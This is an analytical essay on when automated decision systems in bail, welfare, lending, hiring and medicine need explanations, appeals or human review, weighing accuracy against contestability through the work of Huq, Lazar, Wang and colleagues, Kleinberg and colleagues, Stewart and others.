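Creel and Hellman object when many institutions make the same mistake about the same person. A hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces does limited harm, because other managers have other quirks. But more than a third of America's hundred largest companies used the same screening product, HireVue, according to a 2021 source they cite. An applicant whom a widely used product misjudges may lose her chance with many employers at once. Switching products may not help if the developers trained them on the same data. For instance, image classifiers trained on one popular collection of photographs tend to share its quirks, and have mistaken a squirrel on a wet stone for a sea lion with high confidence.

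Creel and Hellman's remedy is to choose at random, for each application, among several models that perform about equally well. Suppose Juan and Alice are equally qualified, and one model's only mistake is to reject Juan while another's is to reject Alice. If every employer uses the same model, either Juan or Alice never gets an interview, whereas random choice gives each of them a chance. This spreads the mistakes around without correcting any, and Juan still cannot show an employer that he is qualified. Random choice also works best where there are many employers. Telangana is the only issuer of its food cards, so a family that it wrongly excludes cannot apply elsewhere. On Creel and Hellman's reasoning, exclusion on that scale needs a strong justification even when the method is rational.

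Lazar gives a political argument for requiring reasons for decisions. He thinks citizens must be able to tell whether the people they authorise to govern are using that power properly. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of it. One of them orders you to pick up some rubbish. The town really did choose her, but since nobody can check, Lazar doubts that her order gives you any reason to obey. A government would have a similar problem if its software followed the law perfectly but nobody could verify that it did. To solve this, Lazar wants the government to disclose such things as the rules it applied, the evidence it used, who authorised the system and whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result. It would not have to explain every detail of its model.

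One objection is that people often care more about accuracy than explanations. Many patients would choose the treatment that works better, even if doctors could explain only the other one. Lazar replies that medicine has safeguards that governments and companies often lack. Researchers can test treatments in controlled trials, patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. By contrast, if a judge detains a defendant because software predicts a new offence, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. This is a good reply for bail, but it is weaker when an agency can check the correct answer, such as whether a family owns a car. The agency could then test its system properly, and the dispute would be about whether people have good reasons to trust the agency and whether it shares their interests.

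Lazar thinks that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community. In his view, if an official reaches the right decision improperly, the person affected often has no valid complaint, but her fellow citizens do. He also thinks that explaining the whole system may be enough, without explaining each decision. This part of his argument supports public disclosure more directly than individual appeals, and it is compatible with Huq's view that the values of participation and reason-giving do not require a human decision-maker. But Lazar also thinks that proper procedure requires a chance to see the evidence and mount a defence, so he would not accept disclosure as a complete substitute for a hearing.

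### Treating people as individuals

People sometimes object that a statistical system judges them by what others have done. As an argument about accuracy, the objection runs like this:

- It is wrong to hold someone responsible for an act merely because most people in the same position committed it.
- A system can be very accurate without having any other evidence about the person.
- Therefore its accuracy may not justify holding that person responsible.

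The classic example is the gatecrasher case from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. There were no tickets or witnesses. The probability that any given spectator got in without paying is therefore 50.1 percent. Civil courts in Britain and the United States usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not, so the organisers could apparently sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including 499 against people who had paid.

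Most people feel that the organisers should lose, and a higher probability that the man didn't pay does not clearly change this. If only 20 people had paid, the probability would be 98 percent, but the organisers would still know nothing about the man they were suing except that he was there. Yet courts do find against people on the word of an eyewitness, who may well be right less than 98 percent of the time, which raises the question of what an eyewitness adds that the statistics lack.

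Judith Jarvis Thomson answered that the testimony is causally connected to the act. The witness accuses the man because she saw him climb the fence, but his climbing it does not explain why most of the others did. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argue that if he had paid, the witness would probably not have accused him, but the statistics would have been almost the same. They think this matters because of incentives. If a court will hold spectators liable because most of the crowd did not pay, buying a ticket does not protect anyone, and people have less reason to buy one. Martin Smith argues that a false accusation by an eyewitness would need explaining, perhaps by bad light or a grudge, but nothing would need explaining if the man turned out to be one of the few who had paid.

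Sceptics reply that all evidence is statistical in the end. A court believes an eyewitness because people who stand close by in good light are usually right. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report a similar point by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer about car insurance. A skilled driver with a red sports car may ask his insurer to treat him as an individual. The insurer can record his driving, but it can interpret the recordings only by comparing them with those of other drivers. On this view, he is asking for a comparison that takes more facts into account. Sceptics can also argue that if courts relied on witnesses who were right 80 percent of the time and rejected statistics that were right 98 percent of the time, they would wrongly hold 200 in every 1,000 defendants liable instead of 20.

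I think the sceptics are right that every decision involves generalisation, but that does not refute the point about what would have happened if the man had paid. Whether evidence changes with a person's conduct is a separate question from whether people need generalisations to interpret it.

The distinction matters for a welfare agency's list of suspected fraudsters. If the software flags a woman because fraud is common among people of her age in her neighbourhood, her own honesty makes no difference. If it flags her because payroll records show wages she did not declare, declaring them would usually have prevented the flag. Bee's case was of the second kind, except that the record was wrong. The objection to bare statistics therefore applies only to some automated accusations. It is also weaker for loans and insurance, where the institution is estimating a risk, not blaming anyone for a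 past act.

Even someone sceptical of letting people respond has a reason to allow it. Schauer thinks it is acceptable for decision-makers to stop gathering information once it costs more than it is worth. But Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the affected person is often willing and able to supply the missing facts at little cost, so a system that doesn't let them do so may not meet Schauer's own standard.

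### Failure on its own terms

Wang and colleagues do not rely on any particular theory of legitimacy. Their argument is about predictive optimization, the kind of automation that bases decisions on predicted outcomes:

- The public has accepted these systems because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so keeping those promises is a minimum condition of legitimacy.
- The systems tend to break the promises, for reasons that redesign cannot easily remove.
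- Therefore people should presume that such a system is illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise.

To test this, they went through 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They then chose eight that were consequential, still in use and well enough documented to study. These systems predict reoffending or missed court dates (COMPAS), child maltreatment, job performance, dropping out of education, loan repayment, suicide, medical need and life insurance risk.

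Wang and colleagues make seven criticisms. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the thing predicted may be a poor substitute for what matters, and the training data may not match the people the system is used on. Social outcomes are hard to predict, error rates can differ between groups in ways that no adjustment fixes, people cannot adequately contest the results, and some people learn to game the system. COMPAS illustrates several of these problems. It was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a simple model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS with 137. Its questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and they can easily guess which answer is safer. Predicting who will miss a court date also does not reveal that simply sending reminders helps.

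Wang and colleagues found some evidence for all seven criticisms in all eight cases, but its strength varies. Some of it comes from studies of the system itself, and some, which is weaker, comes from studies of similar systems or their own analysis. For Velogica, the life insurance tool, the evidence for all seven criticisms is of the weaker kind. They plausibly blame this partly on companies' secrecy, but they still have only good reasons to expect the flaws in Velogica and haven't demonstrated them. The eight systems are also prominent ones rather than a random sample, so the presumption depends on their further argument that the flaws come from steps every developer of such a system has to take.

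None of the eight systems seemed to offer adequate contestability, which Wang and colleagues say requires an explanation, access to one's data and to details of the model, and an accessible way to get a decision reviewed and corrected. Defendants could not correct false criminal records that COMPAS used. In Allegheny County, a glitch gave some families the wrong maltreatment scores, and the families could not challenge the scores because they did not know about the glitch.

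Wang and colleagues also argue that adequate contestability would undercut the savings developers promise. Velogica's developer claims that humans underwrite fewer than 5 percent of applications, but explaining models and reviewing appeals would require more human labor. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, at $40 each with clerks and $2 each with software, and a review costs $300. The software saves $3.8 million before reviews. If 3,000 people ask for one, the agency still saves $2.9 million, but the saving disappears at about 12,700 reviews. Wang and colleagues give good reasons to expect large overheads, but no figures that show whether a typical agency reaches that point. Even if it doesn't, an agency that leaves out the cost of explanations and appeals overstates its savings.

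Stone and Mittelstadt object that this approach still treats good performance as if it gave decision-makers the right to decide. If critics attack a system for being inaccurate, unfair and inefficient, its developer may conclude that fixing those problems would make it legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that Wang and colleagues call accuracy, fairness and efficiency necessary but not sufficient, so they are objecting to the emphasis on performance. Wang and colleagues chose that emphasis because decision-makers can easily dismiss objections to a whole institution as outside their control. It is an effective way to challenge a system that performs badly, but critics would need a different argument against one that performs well.

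### If the software never made a mistake

Suppose a system always gave the correct answer, and everyone knew it. The argument from authority would survive, unless Arneson is right that results are what confer the right to rule. Joe would still not be a magistrate. (Whether the public would recognise his decisions as rightful, which is Abiri's concern, is a separate matter.)

If predictions were perfect, nobody would need an explanation to find mistakes, but citizens could still ask who chose the rule and why. A hospital that predicted every patient's costs perfectly could still be wrong to allocate care by cost. Wang and colleagues' complaints about inaccuracy would no longer apply, but some of their other criticisms would, because a perfect prediction of the wrong thing is still a poor basis for a decision. The gatecrasher puzzle would also disappear, because if all 1,000 spectators had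 climbed the fence, the organisers could fairly sue every one of them.

If a system made no mistakes, people could only appeal against its rules. Much of the case for letting individuals contest decisions is therefore that institutions make mistakes. Greater accuracy weakens that case in one respect, because fewer people need to appeal. But when an agency cuts its error rate from 2 percent to 1 percent, the improvement does not help the 1 percent of people whose cases it still gets wrong.

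### Stakes, choice and public power

All these arguments matter less when little is at stake. Wang and colleagues give the example of a travel agency that predicts who may want a holiday and sends them advertisements. Hardly anyone needs a right to appeal against that. Wang and colleagues also think that imposing a burden, such as detention, needs more justification than refusing an opportunity. This fits the gatecrasher case, where the organisers want to make someone pay. A social media company's decision to demote one post may not matter much, but Lazar thinks its decisions about millions of posts can shape public debate, and that the company owes the public an explanation of the system as a whole.

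Whether people can choose another decision-maker matters most to the arguments about reasons and exclusion. A borrower whom one lender refuses for a silly reason can try another, unless the other lenders use the same software or data. A public agency usually has no competitors. Private companies can be in the same position, and Wang and colleagues note that this is true of the firms that run standardised tests for university applicants.

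Governments also face a stricter demand to show their authority and give reasons, because people cannot opt out of their rules. Private firms have more latitude, but less when their decisions have serious consequences or when they act for the state. Pretrial detention has nearly all the features that strengthen these arguments. The defendant may lose his liberty, he cannot choose another court, and a private company may have designed the score that the judge sees.

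## What is the best case for accuracy without individual appeals?

Defenders of automation also find some of their best evidence in pretrial detention. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to estimate what would have happened if software had chosen whom to release before trial. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not come back to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that risk. They estimated that the software could have cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in missed appearances.

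If judges jail 260 of every 1,000 defendants, the second option keeps about 109 of them out of jail. None of the 109 has to prove anything or wait for a hearing. An appeals system would have to overturn two in five detentions to free as many people. The case for accuracy without appeals starts from the idea that avoiding a mistake is worth more to people than a right to correct it.

These estimates face the problem of selective labels, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed it by comparing lenient and strict judges in New York, where cases were assigned more or less at random. Suppose the lenient judges release 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 135 of those miss court. Stricter judges release 800 of a similar 1,000, and 110 miss court. The model then selects the 100 defendants it rates riskiest from the lenient judges' 900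 to be jailed. If 50 of those 100 missed court, only 85 of the remaining 800 did, compared with 110 of the stricter judges' 800. Every outcome in this comparison is known, because the model selects only from people whom a judge released.

The method cannot show what jailed defendants would have done if software had released them, so for the headline figures the researchers had to assume they would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. A judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the records lack, such as whether the defendant's family came. But the judges were not obviously good at using such clues. They released about half of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released missed court. Still, nobody has tried releasing defendants this way, so the estimates are weaker evidence than a field trial would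 be.

Flint, Michigan, tried both options, though not in a controlled experiment. After lead got into its water, the city had to replace its lead pipes without reliable records of which houses had them. It used a machine-learning model to decide where to dig, and in 2017 crews found pipes that needed replacing at about 70 percent of the houses they checked. In 2018 the city dropped the model under pressure from residents who did not want crews to skip their homes, and that share fell to about 15 percent. Alexis Madrigal reported both figures in The Atlantic in 2019.

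Some of the fall was probably unavoidable, because the crews had already dug at many of the houses most likely to have lead pipes. Residents also reasonably worried that a family whose house the model skipped might never learn that it had a lead pipe. But some families with bad pipes kept waiting while crews dug up good pipes to reassure others. Flint could have used the model to decide the order of the work and also dug at any house whose owner asked.

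### Compared with what?

Coglianese argues in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* that governments can choose either software or the officials they have. Those officials get tired, forget things, favour evidence that confirms what they already think, and may hold racial prejudices they are unaware of. Groups of officials have further problems, such as groupthink. Critics often compare software with a careful official who has plenty of time, but Coglianese objects that governments do not have the option of "a Platonic ideal". Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, call human decision processes algorithms too, and argue that they can be harder to understand and easier to abuse than digital ones.

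Officials are also slow. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, Coglianese and Lai's short version of the argument in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority. In early 2022 the agency estimated that it still had as many as 35 million returns from the previous year to process, and it planned to hire up to 10,000 people to do it. Someone waiting for a refund may be worse off with a correct decision next year than with a slightly less reliable one now. Neither accuracy scores nor demands for more hearings account for this harm from delay.

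None of this shows that institutions can do without appeals. Coglianese and Lai count administrative and judicial procedures among the human algorithms, and those procedures usually include some form of review. If an agency replaces its clerks with software and abolishes appeals, the fair comparison is between the software and the clerks together with the appeals that corrected their mistakes. Coglianese and Lai do not propose abolishing appeals. They want agencies to decide case by case, use software only where the goal is clear and the data are good, check that it improves on the existing process, and plan for accountability and public participation.

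### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq asks whether people should have a right to a human decision when the state would otherwise decide by software. People already choose every system's data and goals, so he takes the right to mean that a human must review the case after the software has decided it. He limits the question to decisions that agencies make in large numbers and with enough past data to predict from, such as those about welfare claims and bail. He thinks software is unsuited to moral questions and, for now, to questions about causes, which rules out much of what happens at a trial.

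Huq considers four possible grounds for the right, the first of which is accuracy. American courts treat accuracy as a purpose of fair procedure, but they generally ask whether the whole process keeps errors to an acceptable level, and do not promise each person a correct result. If software makes fewer mistakes than officials, a right to accuracy in this sense favours the software. Huq considers it a serious problem if the remaining mistakes fall mostly on one racial group, but he does not think returning to human decisions would solve it, because officials can distribute their mistakes just as unevenly and make more of them.

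His second ground is the interests of the person affected, which include taking part in the decision. People may want to be heard even when it doesn't change the outcome. Huq doubts that a human decision serves this interest well. A welfare applicant may have to describe her failings to a hurried stranger who dislikes her, and she may find a machine less humiliating. He mentions a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. In a footnote, however, he admits he may not have a complete answer to the view that a state has no moral claim on people's obedience unless it lets them take part, and evidence that hearings are unpleasant does not answer that view.

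Giving reasons is the harder case, because what a person says may show that the decision is wrong. Huq cites an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. Her case resembles Bismillah Bee's, and it seems to show why people need someone to appeal to.

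Huq replies that a policy cannot be designed for Catherine Taylor alone. People with no valid claim (he calls them Elizabeth Taylors) will appeal too, and reviewers cannot always tell the difference. If 50 people whom the software wrongly refused and 600 whom it rightly refused all appeal, and the reviewer decides 90 percent of each group correctly, she grants 45 deserved claims and 60 undeserved ones. The total number of errors rises from 50 to 65, before counting the cost of the appeals. Huq adds that money paid on an undeserved claim could have gone to someone in need, and that a wrongly released defendant may commit a violent crime.

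The arithmetic depends on who appeals and how well reviewers judge, both of which vary. It also depends on counting every mistake equally. If wrongly refusing food to one family is twice as bad as wrongly giving it to another, the same appeals do more good than harm.

Huq has two further replies. The first is that where the law sets a fixed list of relevant facts, an applicant gains nothing by raising new ones. But Telangana's rule about cars was fixed, and Bee's complaint was that the state had the wrong fact. Huq acknowledges that flawed records make the argument for hearing people more appealing, especially since agencies can have financial reasons to leave the records uncorrected. His second reply is that an agency with a faulty system should repair it for everyone instead of helping people one at a time. Better record matching would have helped other families in Bee's position, but it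 would have helped Bee only if the state had also reconsidered her application.

The third ground concerns how the state reaches its decisions. One version is that the state must act on reasons. Huq points out that it often gives none, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that software does embody reasons, which its designers supplied when they chose its goal and data. Another version is that the state should treat people as individuals. Huq accepts one objection to bare statistical evidence, that punishing people on it does not deter them, but he thinks this is the state's concern and gives the individual no complaint. He adds that the objection hardly applies to most government software, because it makes predictions. His reply about deterrence is inadequate, because a man whom a court holds liable for gatecrashing after he bought a ticket has a complaint of his own, whatever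 happens to other people's incentives.

Finally, Huq considers the effects on society. Software makes it cheaper for a state to use its powers, so the state may use them more. It also gives large organisations with a lot of data an advantage over everyone else. Huq shares these worries but doubts that individuals can correct an imbalance of power by each asking for a human decision. He would rather deal with the concentration of power directly.

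### What a wrongly refused person would get

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual standards of its industry. He says more work is needed to specify what due process, privacy and equality require.

Huq is clearer about what the right would not cover. He writes that the question about Catherine Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made a mistake in her case. If a woman loses housing assistance because the software confuses people who share common surnames, the system is flawed. She could demand a repair and, although Huq does not say so, presumably a new decision. If another woman loses it because of a single typing error in an otherwise excellent system, the mistake may, on his account, be one that any good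 system makes, and it is hard to see what she could claim.

Huq defends this by comparing it to criminal trials, where the reasonable-doubt standard means we tolerate some wrongful convictions. But a convicted defendant has had a lawyer and a chance to see and answer the evidence, and can usually appeal. The comparison therefore supports tolerating mistakes that remain after a hearing much more than it supports leaving out the hearing.

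A right to correction also need not be a right to a human decision. The second woman could have the typing error corrected and the software run again. Most of Huq's arguments are about the failings of human judgment, so they do not count against rerunning the software. His point about Elizabeth Taylor still counts against it, because someone has to check whether the correction is true. That objection is weaker when a record can settle the matter, as a vehicle register can for car ownership, and stronger for predictions such as whether someone will come back to court, which no register can confirm.

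Huq's preference for checking whole systems has a respectable history. In 1970 the Supreme Court ruled that the state must give welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their benefits. Soon afterwards the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that hearings could not make an agency accurate and that it also needed a system of quality assurance. The Volokh Conspiracy's *System Errors and Due Process* describes his argument, which he called the "management side of due process".

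A hypothetical example shows why he had a point. Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 people, 5,000 of them wrongly, and one in ten of those 5,000 asks for a hearing. Even perfect hearings would correct only 500 mistakes. Suppose the agency also picks 1,000 refusals at random and investigates them thoroughly. It should find about 50 mistakes. If 30 of these come from one fault in its record matching, that fault probably caused about 3,000 of the wrongful refusals. The agency can then repair the fault and reopen the affected files, which would help thousands of people who never complained, including those who did not know they could.

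Mashaw wanted quality assurance in addition to hearings, so his argument does not support replacing hearings with quality assurance. The Volokh Conspiracy also describes a single challenge that led outside experts to examine a program's code. New York's medical examiner used the program, called the Forensic Statistical Tool, to interpret DNA mixtures, and the government kept its code secret. After a defendant objected, a federal judge ordered the code's disclosure. The experts found serious flaws, and the medical examiner stopped using the program. The agency's own quality control had not stopped its use, and a defendant with no power to challenge the program could not have gotten the code disclosed.

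### Why a patient is different from a defendant

Medicine may offer the most persuasive example of accuracy mattering more than anything else. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in Science of an AI system called MAI-DxO. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system uses a simulated panel of clinical experts to work through a case in stages. It chooses questions for the patient, then tests to order, and revises its diagnosis as results come in.

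The researchers tested the system on 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. It diagnosed 83 percent of them correctly, compared with 36 percent for general physicians who could consult textbooks and the internet. On more typical emergency cases, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports 80 percent for the system and 47 percent for physicians.

The physicians were at a disadvantage because hospitals normally send such cases to specialists, a criticism TechCrunch made and a Korean news report repeats (박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). The cases were also simulations, so they did not establish what happens to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. A hospital study is meant to find that out. Some evidence from real cases already exists. In another Science paper,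 published that April, researchers in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of patients an emergency department had already treated. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors.

A patient with a baffling illness could reasonably choose the machine, even if its explanations were poor. In 2019, before such systems existed, the philosopher Alex John London warned that if doctors prefer an explainable tool to a more accurate one, some patients will go undiagnosed or have unnecessary tests.

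However, the patient can refuse the treatment, ask for another test or see a different doctor without first proving that the machine is wrong. In this respect she is in a stronger position than someone with a right of appeal, who is bound by the decision unless she can persuade somebody to change it. The study therefore supports relying on accurate advice, but it provides little evidence about whether accuracy would be enough when people have to obey the decision, as a defendant does when ordered to jail.

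The same diagnosis can move from one category to the other. Suppose the system concludes that a patient does not have a certain disease, and her insurer therefore refuses to pay for the treatment. The system is just as accurate, but she has lost her veto unless she can afford the treatment herself. If the system is wrong about 17 patients in 100, as it was on the hard cases, some of them will now need a way to show the error. Compulsory psychiatric treatment and the allocation of scarce organs raise the same problem, so the distinction depends on whether the person may refuse, rather than on whether the decision is medical or legal.

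### Do better predictions lead to better decisions?

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi reply to the comparison with flawed officials, which they call the "Awful Human Argument". They agree that people often decide badly, but they argue that software does a different job, so doing that job well does not make it a better official. A university choosing students may want good grades, unusual talents and a varied class, and may make an exception for an applicant who faced hardship. Software is good at applying one standard consistently, so if it makes the choice, easily measured qualities may crowd out the rest.

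They also question what "accurate" means for such decisions. There is a correct answer about whether a man committed a robbery, but no similar one about how many years he should spend in prison, because that depends on what punishment is for. A court could have a very good forecast of whether he will reoffend and still not know how much weight to give it.

Solove and Matsumi are right about sentencing and admissions, but their argument has less force against Flint's model, because whether a pipe is made of lead is a matter of fact. New York's bail decisions fall in between. Whether a released defendant returns to court is also a matter of fact, but how many people to jail to prevent one missed appearance is a value judgment. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided settling that question by comparing the software with judges at the same jailing rate. Their software would do at least as well as the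 judges whichever rate the city chose, provided that missed appearances were the only thing that mattered.

A defender could still say that where a right answer exists, the institution should use whatever finds it most often. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, challenges this on grounds of accuracy itself. People care about the final decision, which in high-stakes settings usually comes from an official who has seen the software's output. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 percent of the time on their own and 53.9 percent of the time with advice from software that was 86 percent accurate, mainly because they usually ignored the software when it disagreed with them. People can also trust software too much. Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters an AI assistant to help them evaluate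 job candidates, and those with an 85 percent accurate assistant put in less effort and did worse than those whose assistant was 75 percent accurate.

These experiments show that a model's test score can differ from the accuracy of the institution's decisions. But Huq could use the same results to argue for removing the official, since the software alone would have judged the reviews far better. Buijsman has another argument that would still apply without the official. A test score describes a system on the day of the test, while a decision process also includes whatever finds and corrects its mistakes afterwards. If people can challenge decisions and the institution learns from the challenges, a process that starts out slightly less accurate may end up with better results. How often institutions learn from challenges is an empirical question. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system gives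 better results even when these corrections are counted, its results give no reason to reject it, although he thinks people's control over their own lives may be a reason to.

He also describes a way to avoid much of the conflict. A health insurer lets software approve claims that score high enough, and the company checks a portion of these approvals. Every other claim goes to an employee, who decides it without the software's help. The software never rejects a claim, and anyone who is refused can ask a human for the reasons. Many of the claims that reach employees turn out to be valid, so the insurer would have made many mistakes by treating low scores as refusals. It saves less than it would with full automation, but it keeps the savings on the easy cases.

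### Where the defence is strongest

The insurer doesn't need appeals for approved claims because the people affected have nothing to complain about. Some decisions that can hurt people are also good candidates for going without appeals, if the harm is small and easy to undo. Suppose a tax office uses software to decide which returns to process first, and it wrongly puts yours near the back, so your refund arrives a few weeks late. A hearing might take longer than the wait, and it would take staff away from processing returns. A defendant who spends those weeks in jail, however, may lose his job or his home, and he can't get the time back.

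The case is also stronger if the institution can find its mistakes without relying on complaints. In Flint, a crew that dug in the wrong place could see that the pipe was sound. To estimate how many lead pipes it was missing, the city could have dug at a random sample of the houses the model skipped. An institution with records like these can measure how accurate its actual decisions are. A bail court cannot collect the same evidence about the people it jails unless it releases some of them.

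The case for refusing appeals also depends on how much the affected person knows. Most homeowners don't know what their water pipes are made of, so the city loses little by not asking them. When people do know the relevant fact, as Bee did, an institution that refuses to listen makes its decisions less accurate, which weakens the argument that accuracy justifies the refusal.

New York's bail decisions provide the strongest numbers in the case for accuracy without appeals, but they meet few of these conditions. They are coercive, the harm is hard to reverse, and the court never sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Still, it would be perverse to keep two-fifths of the jailed defendants locked up because the software that could have released them offers no appeal. The city could let the software release people automatically, as the insurer approves claims, and require a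 hearing for everyone else. It would then have to measure how much of the estimated gain remained once judges decided the other cases.

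## What does a person need in order to contest a decision, and what gets in the way?

A hearing would do little for a jailed defendant if he could not find out what the software's score was based on, or if the judge had no power to depart from it. Stewart describes five points at which a challenge to an automated decision can fail:

1. The person gets no reasons. An employer turns down a job application and does not say why.
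2. She gets reasons but no evidence. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of a COMPAS score, and he could not see how the program weighed its inputs or how it had scored similar defendants. The state's supreme court upheld the use of the score in 2016.
3. She has evidence but no forum. A social media platform takes down a post and tells the user when it did so, but offers no appeal.
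4. The forum has no standards. A platform sets up a review panel but publishes no rules or past decisions, so users cannot tell what would persuade it.
5. She wins but gets no remedy. A credit bureau admits that an entry is wrong and leaves it in her file.

Solving one of these problems may not help if another remains, as Bismillah Bee's case showed. Stewart thinks researchers and legislators have focused on giving people reasons, but he is most concerned about the lack of evidence.

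### What happened in 168 legal cases

To see how much evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people, or agencies acting for them, challenged decisions that involved algorithms. The cases concern work, housing, health care, policing, welfare, credit and online platforms. He counted a case as a success if it ended in a judgment, court order or regulator's finding against the organisation, or in a settlement of at least $50,000.

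Claimants had full access to evidence if they had the system's inputs and outputs, and either its logic or enough comparable cases to test it. They had partial access if they saw some outputs or could infer a pattern from overall statistics.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Claimants with access to at least some evidence won 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those with none won 1 of 11. That one success came in California in 2021, when a public outcry and pressure from legislators ended mass lockouts from unemployment benefits. Detailed explanations seemed to make no difference. Claimants with evidence won 94 percent of the time whether the organisation had explained its decision in detail or not at all, and the four claimants with a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

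Evidence cannot win a case if the law does not recognise the claim. All six cases that failed despite full access were against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, an American law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, although the Supreme Court decided one of the six, Twitter v. Taamneh, under an anti-terrorism law instead.

Selection may explain some of the gap between the 9 percent win rate without evidence and the 93 percent rate with it, so the gap does not measure how much access to evidence improves a person's chance of winning. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a case already looks strong, and lawyers prefer clients who can prove their claims. Claimants who get the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the case, so it is never counted as a loss. Government agencies had evidence in all 34 of their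 resolved cases, but they also choose which cases to bring. Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and does not claim that access causes success.

His coding rules probably add to the gap. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and no access if they could only say that it was biased. But people with a specific complaint are more likely to win, however they came by it. Some losses also had little to do with evidence. In two cases against Uber, the claimants lost because courts enforced agreements to go to private arbitration.

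Stewart coded every case himself. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, he reached the same answer about access in 47 and about the outcome in 48. He was fairly consistent, but another researcher might have read the cases differently. The paper is also inconsistent about three lawsuits. Its text describes them as lost despite access to evidence, while its case list records them as having had none. According to the list, 1 of 14 cases without access succeeded. The pattern still holds with the list's figures, though it rests on very few cases.

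Stewart thinks it is unfair for a claim to fail because the claimant could not get the evidence, rather than because the evidence is against it. His argument for giving people evidence therefore does not depend on these success rates.

### Why an explanation may reveal someone else's mistake

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should persuade a lender that a refusal was wrong by the lender's own standards. The mistake may be normative (the applicant would have repaid) or epistemic (her true chance of repaying was above the threshold). They find that the usual tools for explaining a model cannot show either kind of mistake.

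One such tool is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the application that would have produced a different result. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 German credit records and found that it refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved a request for 1,382. This looks absurd, since a larger loan is usually harder to repay. (They had deliberately let the model fit its training data too closely. It was right about 68 percent of the test cases, slightly worse than approving everyone.)

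An applicant who is refused a loan when a very similar applicant is approved has good reason to think that the model is wrong about one of them, but she cannot tell which. Suppose the lender requires a 50 percent chance of repayment. It refuses a woman whose true chance is 20 percent and approves a very similar man whose true chance is 25 percent. She can fairly say that they should have received the same answer, but by the lender's standard both should have been refused, so the mistake was approving him.

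Another tool, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one applicant to show which facts raise or lower her score. If the formula fits well and shows that asking for more money raises her score when it should lower it, some of the model's estimates must be wrong, but they may not be wrong enough to change the decision. For example, if the model puts her chance of repaying at 20 percent when it is really 30, the lender will refuse her either way.

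A tool called Anchors looks for a few facts that almost guarantee a certain decision. In the German data, a simpler model refused all 83 training applicants who had certain kinds of current account and wanted more than 31 months to repay. Ten of the 83 also had good savings, and a loan officer might believe that people with good savings should get long loans. If the officer is right, the model was wrong to refuse those ten, but the applicant who receives the explanation may not have good savings.

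All this relies on people's intuitions about lending, which are sometimes wrong. For example, a lender can have a good legal reason to treat two applicants differently even if they are identical except that one is 17 and the other 18. Almost every model makes some mistakes, so finding one in a case similar to the applicant's is a reason to look more closely at the applicant's decision, but not by itself a reason to reverse it.

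### Three grounds for reversing a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues think that any of three things can justify reversing a decision: false data, predictive multiplicity (similarly accurate models disagreeing about the same person), or neglected facts. Suppose Nadia applies to a lender that approves anyone with more than an 80 percent chance of repaying. Its software estimates her chance at 74 percent and rejects her application.

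She asks for her file and finds a default that belongs to another woman with the same name. When the lender removes the entry and runs the software again, the estimate rises to 86 percent. This is the clearest ground for reversal, because she now qualifies under the lender's own model. The lender could not question the new estimate without also doubting the model it uses for everyone else.

Now suppose the file was accurate, but 45 of 100 equally good models approve her. Unless the lender had a good reason to prefer its own model, the chance of a mistake is at least 45 percent, and Nadia can argue that the refusal was close to arbitrary. But this minimum comes from the smaller group of models, so it can never exceed 50 percent and cannot by itself show that the refusal was probably wrong. Whether the lender should reverse the refusal depends on who should get the benefit of the doubt.

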